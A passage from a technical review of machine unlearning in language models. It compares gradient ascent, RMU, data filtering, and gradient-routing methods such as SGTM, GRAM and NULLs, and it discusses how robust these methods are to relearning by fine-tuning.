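If overlap makes knowledge hard to remove, facts with many connections to others should be especially likely to survive. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tested four models on facts about Harry Potter and about US senators from 2000 to 2010. They call a fact's connectedness "entanglement" but measure it from source texts, not from the model's weights. They linked people, places and other named things that appear together in the Harry Potter books or in Wikipedia articles about the senators. They then scored each prompt by adding up

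(number of mentions) × 0.85^(number of links to the nearest central figure)

over all the names in it. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter once and a character two links away from any central figure once scores 1 + 0.72, or 1.72.

Before unlearning, the models recalled better-connected facts more often, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. The unlearning method WHP, first developed to make a model forget Harry Potter, trains the model to continue prompts with generic text. It weakened the correlations to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent raises the loss on forget data, here with a penalty for changing the output on retain data. It reversed the correlations for every model and both subjects, to between −0.14 and −0.25.

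These relationships are modest, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in recall and one of −0.2 for only 4 percent. The consistent change of sign is still notable, because suppressing all facts equally would push the correlation towards zero, not below it. Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent damages those parameters repeatedly. On this view, overlap makes knowledge easier to remove if the developer wants to remove everything that shares the parameters.

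Shah and colleagues also rewrote prompts to mention more or fewer names without changing the question. After gradient ascent, raising low connectedness scores reduced recall from 0.13 to 0.04, and lowering high scores increased it from 0.37 to 0.62. After WHP, raising low scores increased recall from 0.11 to 0.69, and lowering high scores reduced it from 0.74 to 0.12. They treat this as evidence that connectedness causes the differences in recall.

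But the experiment also casts doubt on their explanation. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change the weights, so if recall rises to 0.62, many of the facts must have survived gradient ascent. The model may have learned to withhold answers when a prompt contains many names from the forget set. The high-scoring prompts also started with better recall than the low-scoring ones (0.37 against 0.13), although a negative correlation would predict the opposite. The study is therefore better evidence that connections affect suppression than that gradient ascent destroys shared parameters.

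### Stream, overlap or objective

The additive residual stream explains how RMU can hide knowledge behind one long vector and why removing that vector restores so much of the knowledge, but it doesn't explain why the knowledge was still in the weights. RMU changes three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, and K-FADE changed MLPs in only four, so anything stored in the other layers was certain to survive. Which layers to change was a design decision that additivity did not force.

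Overlapping representations explain the side effects of unlearning better than they explain why the targeted knowledge survives. Overlap is consistent with RMU's damage to knowledge of virology and computer security. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also report in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* that removing one entity can damage knowledge of others with overlapping representations, even if their subjects are unrelated. But in Deeb and Roger's experiments, unlearning methods often failed to destroy the knowledge in the forget set even without the retain loss. They should have succeeded if overlap with retained knowledge was protecting it.

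The training objective best explains why the knowledge survives. The forget losses fall as soon as the model's output or internal activity changes on hazardous text, and none of them measures what remains in the weights. Training can lower such a loss by making the same change on all hazardous text, such as adding RMU's long vector, and a little fine-tuning can reverse that change. The training claim therefore applies to unlearning too, because erasing knowledge that is already hidden doesn't lower the loss further. The results with CIR and MCU support this explanation, since both techniques keep the residual stream and alter only what training pushes the model to change.

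Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that language models are not organized in a way that lets developers cleanly remove a capability after training. They instead removed medical text from the training data, and the resulting models were ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The filtered models were also transformers, so a residual stream doesn't by itself make a missing subject easy to acquire. But they had no medical knowledge that could overlap with anything else, so the comparison can't show how much overlap matters. Testing that requires a model that learns the subject but stores it in chosen parameters. SGTM is a training method that does this, and it also slows relearning.

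## Training a domain into removable parts: SGTM and GRAM

SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking) is a form of gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Developers decide during training where the model will store the knowledge they want to remove, rather than searching for it in the finished model. The model can keep an ordinary residual stream, so these methods directly test the training claim.

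### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, an example x moves all the weights θ against the gradient of the loss, ∇L(x), with a step size η:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(x)

The simplest form of gradient routing multiplies the gradient, entry by entry, by a mask m(x) that depends on what kind of data x is:

θ_new = θ − η m(x) ∘ ∇L(x)

Suppose a model has three weights, the gradient is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and the step size is 0.1. An ordinary step changes the weights by −0.02, 0.01 and −0.04. With a mask of (0, 0, 1), only the third weight changes. The model still uses all three weights to make predictions, because the mask affects only learning.

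In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced a more general version that can weaken, block or reverse the gradient at any point in the network. They applied it to the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter model. Whenever the next token was " California", they blocked the gradient in every dimension of the stream except the first, from layer 6 to layer 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "California", as well as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had not routed. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California. The experiment shows that a change in training can give a concept its own place in an ordinary stream, though it doesn't rule out that the other dimensions also held information about California.

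Removing knowledge was harder. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology papers and by 1.94 on general text, so the whole model had come to depend on them. They then fine-tuned the model a little on general text to repair it, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training on two examples. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on general text.

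Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found the same dependence. They let repeated stories update only certain neurons and all other text update only the rest. Deleting the neurons for the repeated stories made the model worse at ordinary stories too, and the damage grew as training went on. The model was also worse before the deletion, because the other neurons had never learned from the repeated stories.

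They also proved a result that supports the training claim. In a simplified linear network, memorized text can be stored either in features the network already uses for general purposes or in separate ones. Under their assumptions, gradient descent does not settle on the solution that uses separate features, even though it is available.

### SGTM's three rules

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues designed SGTM to reduce this dependence (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). In their main experiment, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to remove. In each transformer block, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. How the model learned from each text depended on the text's label.

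| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology (forget data) | All | Only the biology weights |
| Labelled as another subject (retain data) | All except the biology weights, which are set to zero | Only the general weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For biology text, SGTM calculates every gradient as usual, then sets those of the general weights to zero. Cloud and colleagues had mostly blocked the gradient at a component's output, which also stops the training signal from passing back through that component to earlier layers. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda on gradient routing, explains that the updates to earlier weights then don't account for how those weights affect the answer through the blocked component. SGTM avoids this problem, so developers can apply it in every layer with less harm to the model.

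The rule for retain data addresses the dependence seen in the earlier experiments. The model regularly makes predictions without the biology weights during training, so the general weights learn to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets the biology weights to zero.

Most text needs no reliable label. In the Wikipedia experiment, only a tenth of the articles on other subjects went into the labelled retain data, and the rest counted as unlabelled.

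### How unlabelled text ends up in the right place

The rule for unlabelled text seems to invite failure. Biology also turns up in articles about medicine, farming and famous scientists, and these articles update all the weights. But the biology weights tend to take up most of what such text teaches about biology, an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They suggest that it happens in three steps:

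1. Labelled examples create useful features in the assigned weights.
2. These features also help to predict related text that has no label, so the model makes smaller errors on it.
3. Smaller errors produce smaller updates, and the general weights have little reason to learn the same features again.

Suppose a general part and a biology part each add a number to a sum, and the right total for biology text is 1. After training on labelled examples, the biology part supplies 0.9, so the error on an unlabelled example is only 0.1. If both parts learn at the same rate, the biology part will end up supplying 0.95 and the general part 0.05, so deleting the biology part removes almost all of the total. If the biology part had been switched off during training on the unlabelled text, the general part would have learned to supply the full 1.

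Addition helps here because the two parts write to the same sum, so one doesn't need to learn what the other already supplies. DEMix, an older method, gives each domain its own MLP and uses only that MLP for the domain's text. When Cloud and colleagues tested DEMix on children's stories, deleting the MLP for the unwanted stories removed nothing unless every unwanted story had a label. When labels were incomplete, deleting the neurons assigned by gradient routing removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did, but it also harmed the model's other predictions more.

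Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge ends up in the general weights despite absorption. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. In one run, the training data for a 64-million-parameter model included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1 percent had leaked into the general weights. Leakage stayed at or below 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models, although the largest was tiny by current standards.

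They also checked which weights unlabelled text mainly updates. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the Spanish weights than in the general ones, which fits the proposed mechanism. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size can't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

### Comparison with data filtering

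The standard of comparison for these methods is data filtering, which Rathi and Radford used to keep medical text out of training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. They searched the training data for words associated with dangerous biology and removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. In a milder version, they ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times what models protected after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

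Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed all the Wikipedia articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general performance, SGTM's model was worse at biology than either filtered model. It also predicted text on medicine, chemistry and the environment better than the strictly filtered model did, because it could learn from those articles. But SGTM slowed training on general knowledge by about 6 percent.

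The researchers then fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained normally on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so SGTM's model had to train on a further two-thirds of that amount to catch up. Its slightly worse general performance may explain some of this delay. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, its relearning eventually converged with that of the weakly filtered model. SGTM's removal is therefore probably about as durable as leaving out the biology articles, and far more durable than RMU's.

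We would expect this result if the training claim is right. The model learned biology and used an ordinary residual stream, yet deleting a few assigned weights removed most of the biology, did little harm elsewhere and left little that sped up relearning. The main weakness is that the models, at 254 million parameters, were too small for a meaningful WMDP test, so we only have evidence about how well they predict biology text, not about whether they can answer dangerous questions.

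### GRAM's added modules

Filtering and SGTM both produce a model that lacks knowledge of a domain, but a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to want a model that knows virology. With filtering, a developer needs two training runs to offer models with and without virology, and more runs to cover more domains. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is meant to produce every version in one run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic and published it in July 2026 in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

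GRAM adds small modules, which are groups of extra neurons, to every MLP block. With N − 1 removable domains, the block's output is

h_out = m(1)E(1)(h_in) + m(2)E(2)(h_in) + … + m(N)E(N)(h_in)

Here h_in is the block's input, E(1) is the large core MLP, and the other E's are the modules, one for each domain. Each m is 1 if the corresponding E is on and 0 if it is off, and m(1) is always 1. The block adds h_out to the residual stream. Switching off a module removes its term from the sum in every block.

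During training, text from a removable domain passes through the core and that domain's module. This text always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time. General text passes through the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core works with or without modules. The label determines which module is on, so there is no learned router.

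Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the shared weights as frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the main experiment, however, the shared weights learned from half of the virology batches. Removal still worked. Absorption is a plausible reason, since the module was present for every virology batch and could learn whatever was specific to virology.

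### Four domains in one model

The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Another 160 million tokens came from four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized or proprietary code. Each module had a tenth as many neurons as the core.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which compares a model with a baseline trained normally on everything:

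compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needed to reach the model's loss) / (all the baseline's training steps)

If the baseline trained for 100,000 steps and a model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60,000, the model's ratio for virology is 0.6. An ideal method would keep the ratio near 1 for general text and for the domains a customer should have access to, and lower it towards 0 for the others. The ratio can't reach 0 in practice, because a model trained only on general English text can still predict many of the words in a virology paper.

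GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, kept domains and removed domains, but filtering required a separate training run for each of the five versions tested. In an earlier test on children's stories, with removable topics such as alien encounters, the average ratio for kept topics was 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for filtering.

Roland and colleagues also fine-tuned the 800-million-parameter models on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. GRAM and filtering held up about equally well. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to give uncertain predictions on unwanted text, lost most of its effect. This fine-tuning was a much milder attack than those on SGTM and on the 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker could recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

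GRAM's main competitor did just as well in this test. It trains a model on general text alone, freezes it, and then trains a LoRA adapter for each domain. So developers can make a domain removable without masking gradients throughout pretraining. In both methods, training on the domain's text changes mostly or only the weights that a developer can delete.

GRAM's modules and the LoRA adapters behaved differently when several domains were on at once. The four modules can be switched on in 16 combinations. GRAM predicted virology equally well with only its virology module on and with all four on, although it had never trained with all four on. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made predictions worse in every domain. Both the modules and the adapters write to a shared stream, so sharing alone can't explain why only the adapters interfered with each other. Roland and colleagues have no clear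 explanation for the difference.

GRAM also did better than filtering and LoRA when labels were incomplete. With half of the training data unlabelled, the average ratio for removed domains was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either of the other methods. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled virology as general text, so the shared weights learned it. GRAM switched on every module for unlabelled text and let all the weights learn, so the virology module could absorb some of it. However, the labels were removed at random. A real classifier might consistently miss one kind of virology paper, and absorption might then work less well.

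### Larger models

The researchers repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three domains. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and the ratio for removed domains fell as the models grew. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can learn from any text, while large models also learn things they can get only from the domain's own text.

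One reason for caution is that the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. Another is that GRAM's result for virology was unexpectedly high at 5 billion parameters, which they attribute to the training settings. The fine-tuning attack also used the same amount of text at every model size. That text was a smaller share of the training data for larger models, which would make them look more resistant.

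Roland and colleagues also note in their summary of the work that larger models are still better at the removed domains in absolute terms, even though the ratio falls. For example, if a small model has a ratio of 0.8 and a large one has 0.5, the large one matches a large baseline halfway through a much longer training run. By that point, the baseline may already predict virology better than the small model does. The falling ratio is therefore little reassurance to a developer who worries about what a model can do, rather than how it compares with an unfiltered model of the same size.

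Nobody has yet worked out how to train a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. That training could strengthen or weaken the separation between domains. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) later applied a different form of gradient routing to larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. It freezes an already trained model and routes new learning into adapters. This can keep newly learned behaviour removable, but it doesn't remove anything the frozen model had already learned.

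### From domains to single articles

SGTM and GRAM remove whole domains and can't change one fact, such as who holds an office. Giving every fact its own module would need an impossible number of neurons. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) gets closer to the level of single facts with a method called NULLs. It trains a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and makes each article removable.

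Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Each article's title determines a random set of 100 sinks, and the model uses only those sinks when it reads that article. Two articles have on average 1.25 sinks in common (100 × 100 / 8,000), so the pool can serve millions of articles. The shared neurons can also learn an article's details, but training on every other article disturbs what they have learned, while the article's sinks change much less often. The sinks therefore tend to learn the details first, which leaves little for the shared neurons to learn.

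The researchers removed an article by using the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without it. Two methods applied after ordinary training damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a second experiment, the researchers made the Harry Potter books removable. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned them about as fast as a model that had never seen them, whereas ten steps of fine-tuning undid a standard unlearning method. NULLs matched an ordinary transformer on four general tests.

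However, a fact that appears in many articles ends up in the shared neurons, so switching off one article's sinks doesn't remove it. Developers must also decide before training what counts as a removable source.

Permanently deleting sinks, instead of switching them off, could also cause problems if done often. Each deletion would remove 100 of the 8,000 sinks, including about 1.25 percent of those that any other article uses. After 55 deletions, the average article would have lost half its sinks.

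### Modules without labels

Gradient routing needs labels showing which text belongs to the domain, at least for some of the text. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, May 2026) showed that useful divisions can form without such labels. EMO is a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for any token. Each layer has 128 experts, which are small MLPs that a router chooses among.

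In a standard model of this kind, the router chooses eight experts separately for each token. The experts tend to specialize in low-level patterns such as prepositions or punctuation, so a single document uses most of them. EMO makes the router choose from the same limited pool for every token in a document. The pool contains the experts that the router favours on average across the document, and its size varies randomly between documents. Since most documents stay on one subject, groups of experts came to specialize in subjects such as health or US politics without subject labels.

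Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts most relevant to a subject and tested the model on that subject.

| Share of experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

With all the experts in place, the two models performed about equally well. They had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in how training constrained the router. A mild constraint produced modules that optimizing for performance alone did not, as a penalty on connections did in evolved networks.

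But keeping a model's knowledge of a subject is easier than removing it. One group of experts may be enough for biology while other experts also contain a good deal of biology knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for a risky subject, but they did not test whether this would remove the knowledge.

### Blurred categories

*EMO* relies on documents that stay on one subject. *SpecDrop* (Wang and Lei, August 2026) examines what happens when categories are less clear. Its networks have parallel branches, each assigned to one or more categories. All the branches contribute to every prediction, but the assigned branch gets more weight. In one network with 20 branches, the assigned branch gets about 11 percent of the weight and each of the others gets about 5 percent. The control is the same network with equal weights.

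| Task | SpecDrop | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images, accuracy | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| ImageNet images, accuracy | 79.9% | 73.4% |
| Text from seven sources, perplexity (lower is better) | 45.4 | 45.3 |

Routing helped a great deal on images, which each belong to one clear category. It made no difference on text, where more than half of the passages mixed at least two topics. Part of the gain on images came from telling the network the category. An ordinary network did even better, at 85.2 and 83.7 percent, when the researchers used the same information to rule out answers from other categories.

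For removing knowledge, accuracy matters less than whether the branches become separate, and on text they did specialize. For 94 percent of the text sources, deleting the assigned branch did the most harm, compared with 6 percent in the control. Blurred categories therefore cancelled the benefit to performance but did not prevent specialization. Wang and Lei did not test how much knowledge of a source remained in the network after its branch was deleted, so the result gives little indication of how complete a removal would be.

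Complete separation raised perplexity. DEMix, which gives each source its own branch and shares nothing between them, had a perplexity of 53.3 on the same text. GRAM and NULLs avoid this increase by keeping a large shared part, but removing a module doesn't remove anything the shared part has learned.

### Working out what was removed

Leaving data out of training may not prevent a model from gaining an ability, because the model may be able to build it from what it still learns. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, and it could then reconstruct 5 to 9 fairly well without having seen them. Gradient routing worked better. The researchers trained a network on all ten digits, routing 0 to 4 into one half of the compressed code and 5 to 9 into the other, with a penalty that favoured small values. A decoder trained on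 the second half alone could reconstruct only 5 to 9. But Cloud and colleagues caution that removing an ability may still harm others that are entangled with it. Removing knowledge of biological weapons could therefore harm a model's general knowledge of biology, since the two overlap heavily.

In the comments on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after release and work out missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that data filtering has the same problem, and that a company running its own model can watch for users who supply large amounts of virology information. The reply added that users would at least need more computing power to make a model work everything out again.

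The objection is stronger for some kinds of knowledge than others. A capable model might derive a method from general chemistry, but it can't deduce the result of an experiment whose outcome depends on details nobody could predict. It would have to find that result somewhere or run the experiment. Re-deriving a fact also doesn't show that the fact was still in the weights, so the objection limits how much removing knowledge can improve safety but doesn't support the persistence claim.

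A model can look up missing knowledge more easily than it can derive it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. A safeguard added after training helped prevent this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

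## Two tests that keep the stream and vary the storage

Researchers have also used masked training, the technique behind SGTM, to study unlearning. In one experiment, they write personal data into chosen weights and check whether unlearning methods change those weights. In another, they train six models in which biology overlaps with other subjects to different degrees, and apply the same unlearning methods to all of them. The models compared all have the same kind of additive stream, so the stream can't explain differences in the results.

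### Searching for the right weights after training

Both experiments build on a dispute about localized unlearning, where a developer finds the weights that seem to hold the unwanted knowledge and trains only those. Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing is little help in choosing where to edit a fact. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked whether knowing where knowledge is stored helps with unlearning it.

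In one test, researchers tried to remove a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Three localization methods each selected 10 percent of the MLP neurons' output vectors for training. All three gave a slightly worse balance of forgetting and retention than training a random 10 percent.

The methods might simply have chosen the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew the right ones:

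1. They fine-tuned all the weights on the questions to be kept.
2. They taught the model the remaining questions by updating only a random 10 percent of the neurons' output vectors.
3. They tried to remove those questions again, changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 percent.

They compared the two choices with four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference.

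This can happen because an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. Suppose two neurons fire at strength 1 on a question about an author, and one of them adds (2, 0), which carries the fact. Setting that neuron's output vector to zero removes the fact from the sum, and so does adding (−2, 0) to the other neuron's output vector. Lee and colleagues trained the "wrong" vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never learned the forget set, and they did so about as well as the "right" ones.

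The two solutions give the same answer but have different weights. If the second neuron only cancels the first, the fact is still stored, and any change that stops the second neuron from firing would make the fact reappear in the model's output. Lee and colleagues didn't test relearning, so their result covers what a model answers immediately after unlearning and doesn't measure how much it still stores.

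Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested relearning and found that the location of the edit matters. They argue that causal tracing favours components that turn a fact into an answer over those that look it up. In one of their tasks, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to name an athlete's sport. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from each layer's activity, and treated the layers where accuracy rose sharply as the ones that look up the fact. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

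As in Deeb and Roger's test, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true answers for half of the edited athletes, then asked it about the other half. Up to 63 percent of the old knowledge came back when they had used causal tracing to choose which weights to edit, compared with about 20 percent when they had edited the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

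However, the relearning comparison was informative for only this task. With more varied facts, retraining recovered little whichever weights they had edited. When they changed the answer for every player of one sport, retraining on half of the facts could teach the model the rest, because the facts were no longer independent.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that tests of unlearning should examine a model's parameters as well as its behaviour. This is difficult in an ordinary model because nobody knows for certain which parameters hold a given fact.

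### Personal data in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LACUNA* by deciding where a model would store the data before training it on that data. They continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal data about 1,200 invented people. The unlearning tests covered email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences.

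The researchers split the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 percent of the weights outside the embeddings, normalization layers and last two blocks, with no overlap between groups. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and the other three the retain set, so text about the two sets updated different weights.

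The models memorized less than models trained without masks, but enough for the test, and their general abilities barely changed. When each group had only 1 or 2 percent of the weights, the models didn't memorize enough of the data to be useful.

To measure an unlearning method's precision, Boglioni and colleagues score every weight by how the method changed it. The precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Suppose two forget weights changed by 5 and 3, and three other weights changed by 4, 2 and 1. The forget weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so the precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that ignores location gets about 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The researchers tried several scores, including one based on whether the change reversed what training had added, and reported each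 method's best result.

They tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex (which uses gradients to choose which modules to train) and SimNPO, which they consider the best current method based on gradients. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced SimNPO in *Simplicity Prevails*. Simple gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of the forget answers without limit, which can wreck the model. An earlier method, NPO (negative preference optimization), slows down as an answer becomes much less likely than it was in the original model. Fan and colleagues point out that NPO can waste effort on answers the original model barely knew, so SimNPO drops the comparison with that model. Its forget loss is the average over forget examples of

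−(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x) − δ)

Here π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to question x, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, σ is the logistic function, and β and δ are constants. Let p be the answer's typical probability per token. If δ is zero, the loss weights each example's push towards forgetting by

2p^β / (1 + p^β)

With β at 10, this is about 0.52 when p is 0.9 but only 0.002 when p is 0.5. So training on an answer almost stops once the model is unlikely to give it, regardless of what the weights still store.

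Finally, the researchers built an oracle, OracleGrad, which is given the location of the forget data and changes only the weights that store them. It uses gradient difference, one of the simple methods that Deeb and Roger tested. The table gives results for email addresses.

| Method | Precision, 1B model | Forget-set answer tokens still correct, 1B | Forget-set answer tokens still correct, 7B | Change in MMLU score, 7B |
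|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 37.1% | +0.2 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 9.8% | −28.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 1.6% | −1.5 points |

SimNPO suppressed most of the answers, but it targeted the weights that held them only slightly more than other weights. Its precision was almost the same for every kind of data and both model sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it lowered MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points, while the oracle lowered them by at most 1.5.

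Boglioni and colleagues found that AlphaEdit couldn't remove some people's data while keeping others' if both sets used the same question format, because the model's activity was too similar for both. AlphaEdit depends on telling keys apart, and facts stored in separate weights can still interfere if their keys are similar. The researchers therefore made the task easier for every method by having each one forget one kind of data, such as email addresses, and keep another.

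### Does knowing the location make unlearning last?

To test whether the data were gone, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the last two blocks of each unlearned model on personal data about other people. They then counted how many of the 100 people in the forget set had data leaked at least once in 200 attempts. The masked storage did not include the last two blocks, so any leaked data, apart from lucky guesses, must have survived in earlier weights.

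For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the forget set, SimNPO leaked less and the oracle leaked least. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle. MemFlex, which usually leaked a lot, leaked no phone numbers from the larger model. SimNPO and the oracle also tended to leak the same people's data, so some facts may be hard to remove wherever a method changes the model.

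The exceptions matter because numbers are probably a better test of what a model has stored. A model may sometimes guess an email address it hasn't stored, because the address is often partly predictable from the person's name. A licence number is much harder to guess, and for licence numbers, knowing the location gave no advantage over SimNPO. The attack changed only two blocks, so it may also have been too weak to show a difference between the two methods.

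Another difficulty is that the oracle differs from SimNPO in both loss and location. A fairer comparison would run gradient difference on the right weights and on an equal number of random ones, but Boglioni and colleagues report no such control. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found no benefit, though they measured only immediate results.

Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, provide further evidence that the best place to make a change may not be where the fact is stored. They taught Qwen2.5-7B synthetic facts, storing each either in the model's original weights or in a LoRA adapter. Using a localization score, they could distinguish the two almost perfectly (0.981, on the same scale as LACUNA's precision). They then tried to unlearn 36 facts through each part. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of them, so the better place to intervene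 was where the fact was stored in only 17 of the 36 cases.

Qian and colleagues scored these runs by how much the model forgot minus the damage to other behaviour, and left stronger attacks to future work. Like Lee and colleagues, they therefore tested which changes best suppress an answer. Guo and colleagues and LACUNA also tested whether the knowledge could return. Location may matter little for suppression and more for erasure, which would reconcile most of these results. The evidence that it matters more for erasure is still thin, since it comes from one task about athletes and an oracle that clearly beat SimNPO on only some kinds of data.

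LACUNA's storage is also artificial. Boglioni and colleagues scattered each group's data over random individual weights and kept the forget and retain data in separate ones, whereas ordinary training lets any text update any weight. They acknowledge that ordinary models may not confine memories this way. A method that works well when given the right 15 percent of the weights may not work in a model where the same weights hold hundreds of other facts.

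### Six models with graded entanglement

LACUNA keeps the forget and retain data apart in every model, so it can't show how unlearning changes as the two become more mixed. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied the mixing directly. They trained six 254-million-parameter models with the same architecture on the same English Wikipedia data, and treated biology as the knowledge to remove.

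The researchers trained one model normally throughout and used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training in the others. Unlike in the original SGTM experiment, they kept the biology weights after training, so every unlearning method started with a complete model and no information about how it had been trained.

The researchers checked the result by comparing the models' final-layer activity on biology text with their activity on other text. One of their three measures, the variance entanglement score, divides the spread within the two groups by the distance between them:

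E = (V_f + V_r) / (‖μ_f − μ‖² + ‖μ_r − μ‖²)

μ_f and μ_r are the means of the forget and retain examples, and μ is the mean of all the examples. V_f and V_r are the average squared distances of the forget and retain examples from their own group's mean. Suppose each example is a single number, with retain examples at 0 and 2 and forget examples at 4 and 6. The score is (1 + 1)/(4 + 4), or 0.25. If the forget examples move to 8 and 10, the score falls to 2/32, or about 0.06.

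Biology became more separate on all three measures as the share of SGTM training rose. Most of the change came between 40 and 60 percent, so the models fell roughly into two groups of three, one more entangled than the other.

Wybitul and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to every model:

- WGA (weighted gradient ascent) raises the loss on biology text, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set.
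- WDR (weight divergence regularization) pushes the weights away from their original values while training on the retain set.
- RMU disrupts the model's internal activity on biology text.

They compared the models at equal forgetting, once each model's loss on biology text had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the right next token had fallen by about a third. They measured the unintended damage as the rise in loss on retained text.

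With WGA and RMU, unlearning did about four times as much damage to the model with ordinary training as to the least entangled models. With WDR, it did about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped. The effect may be smaller because WDR's objective doesn't use biology text. It disturbs the weights generally and uses retain data to repair what should stay, so it has less opportunity to benefit from biology being separate.

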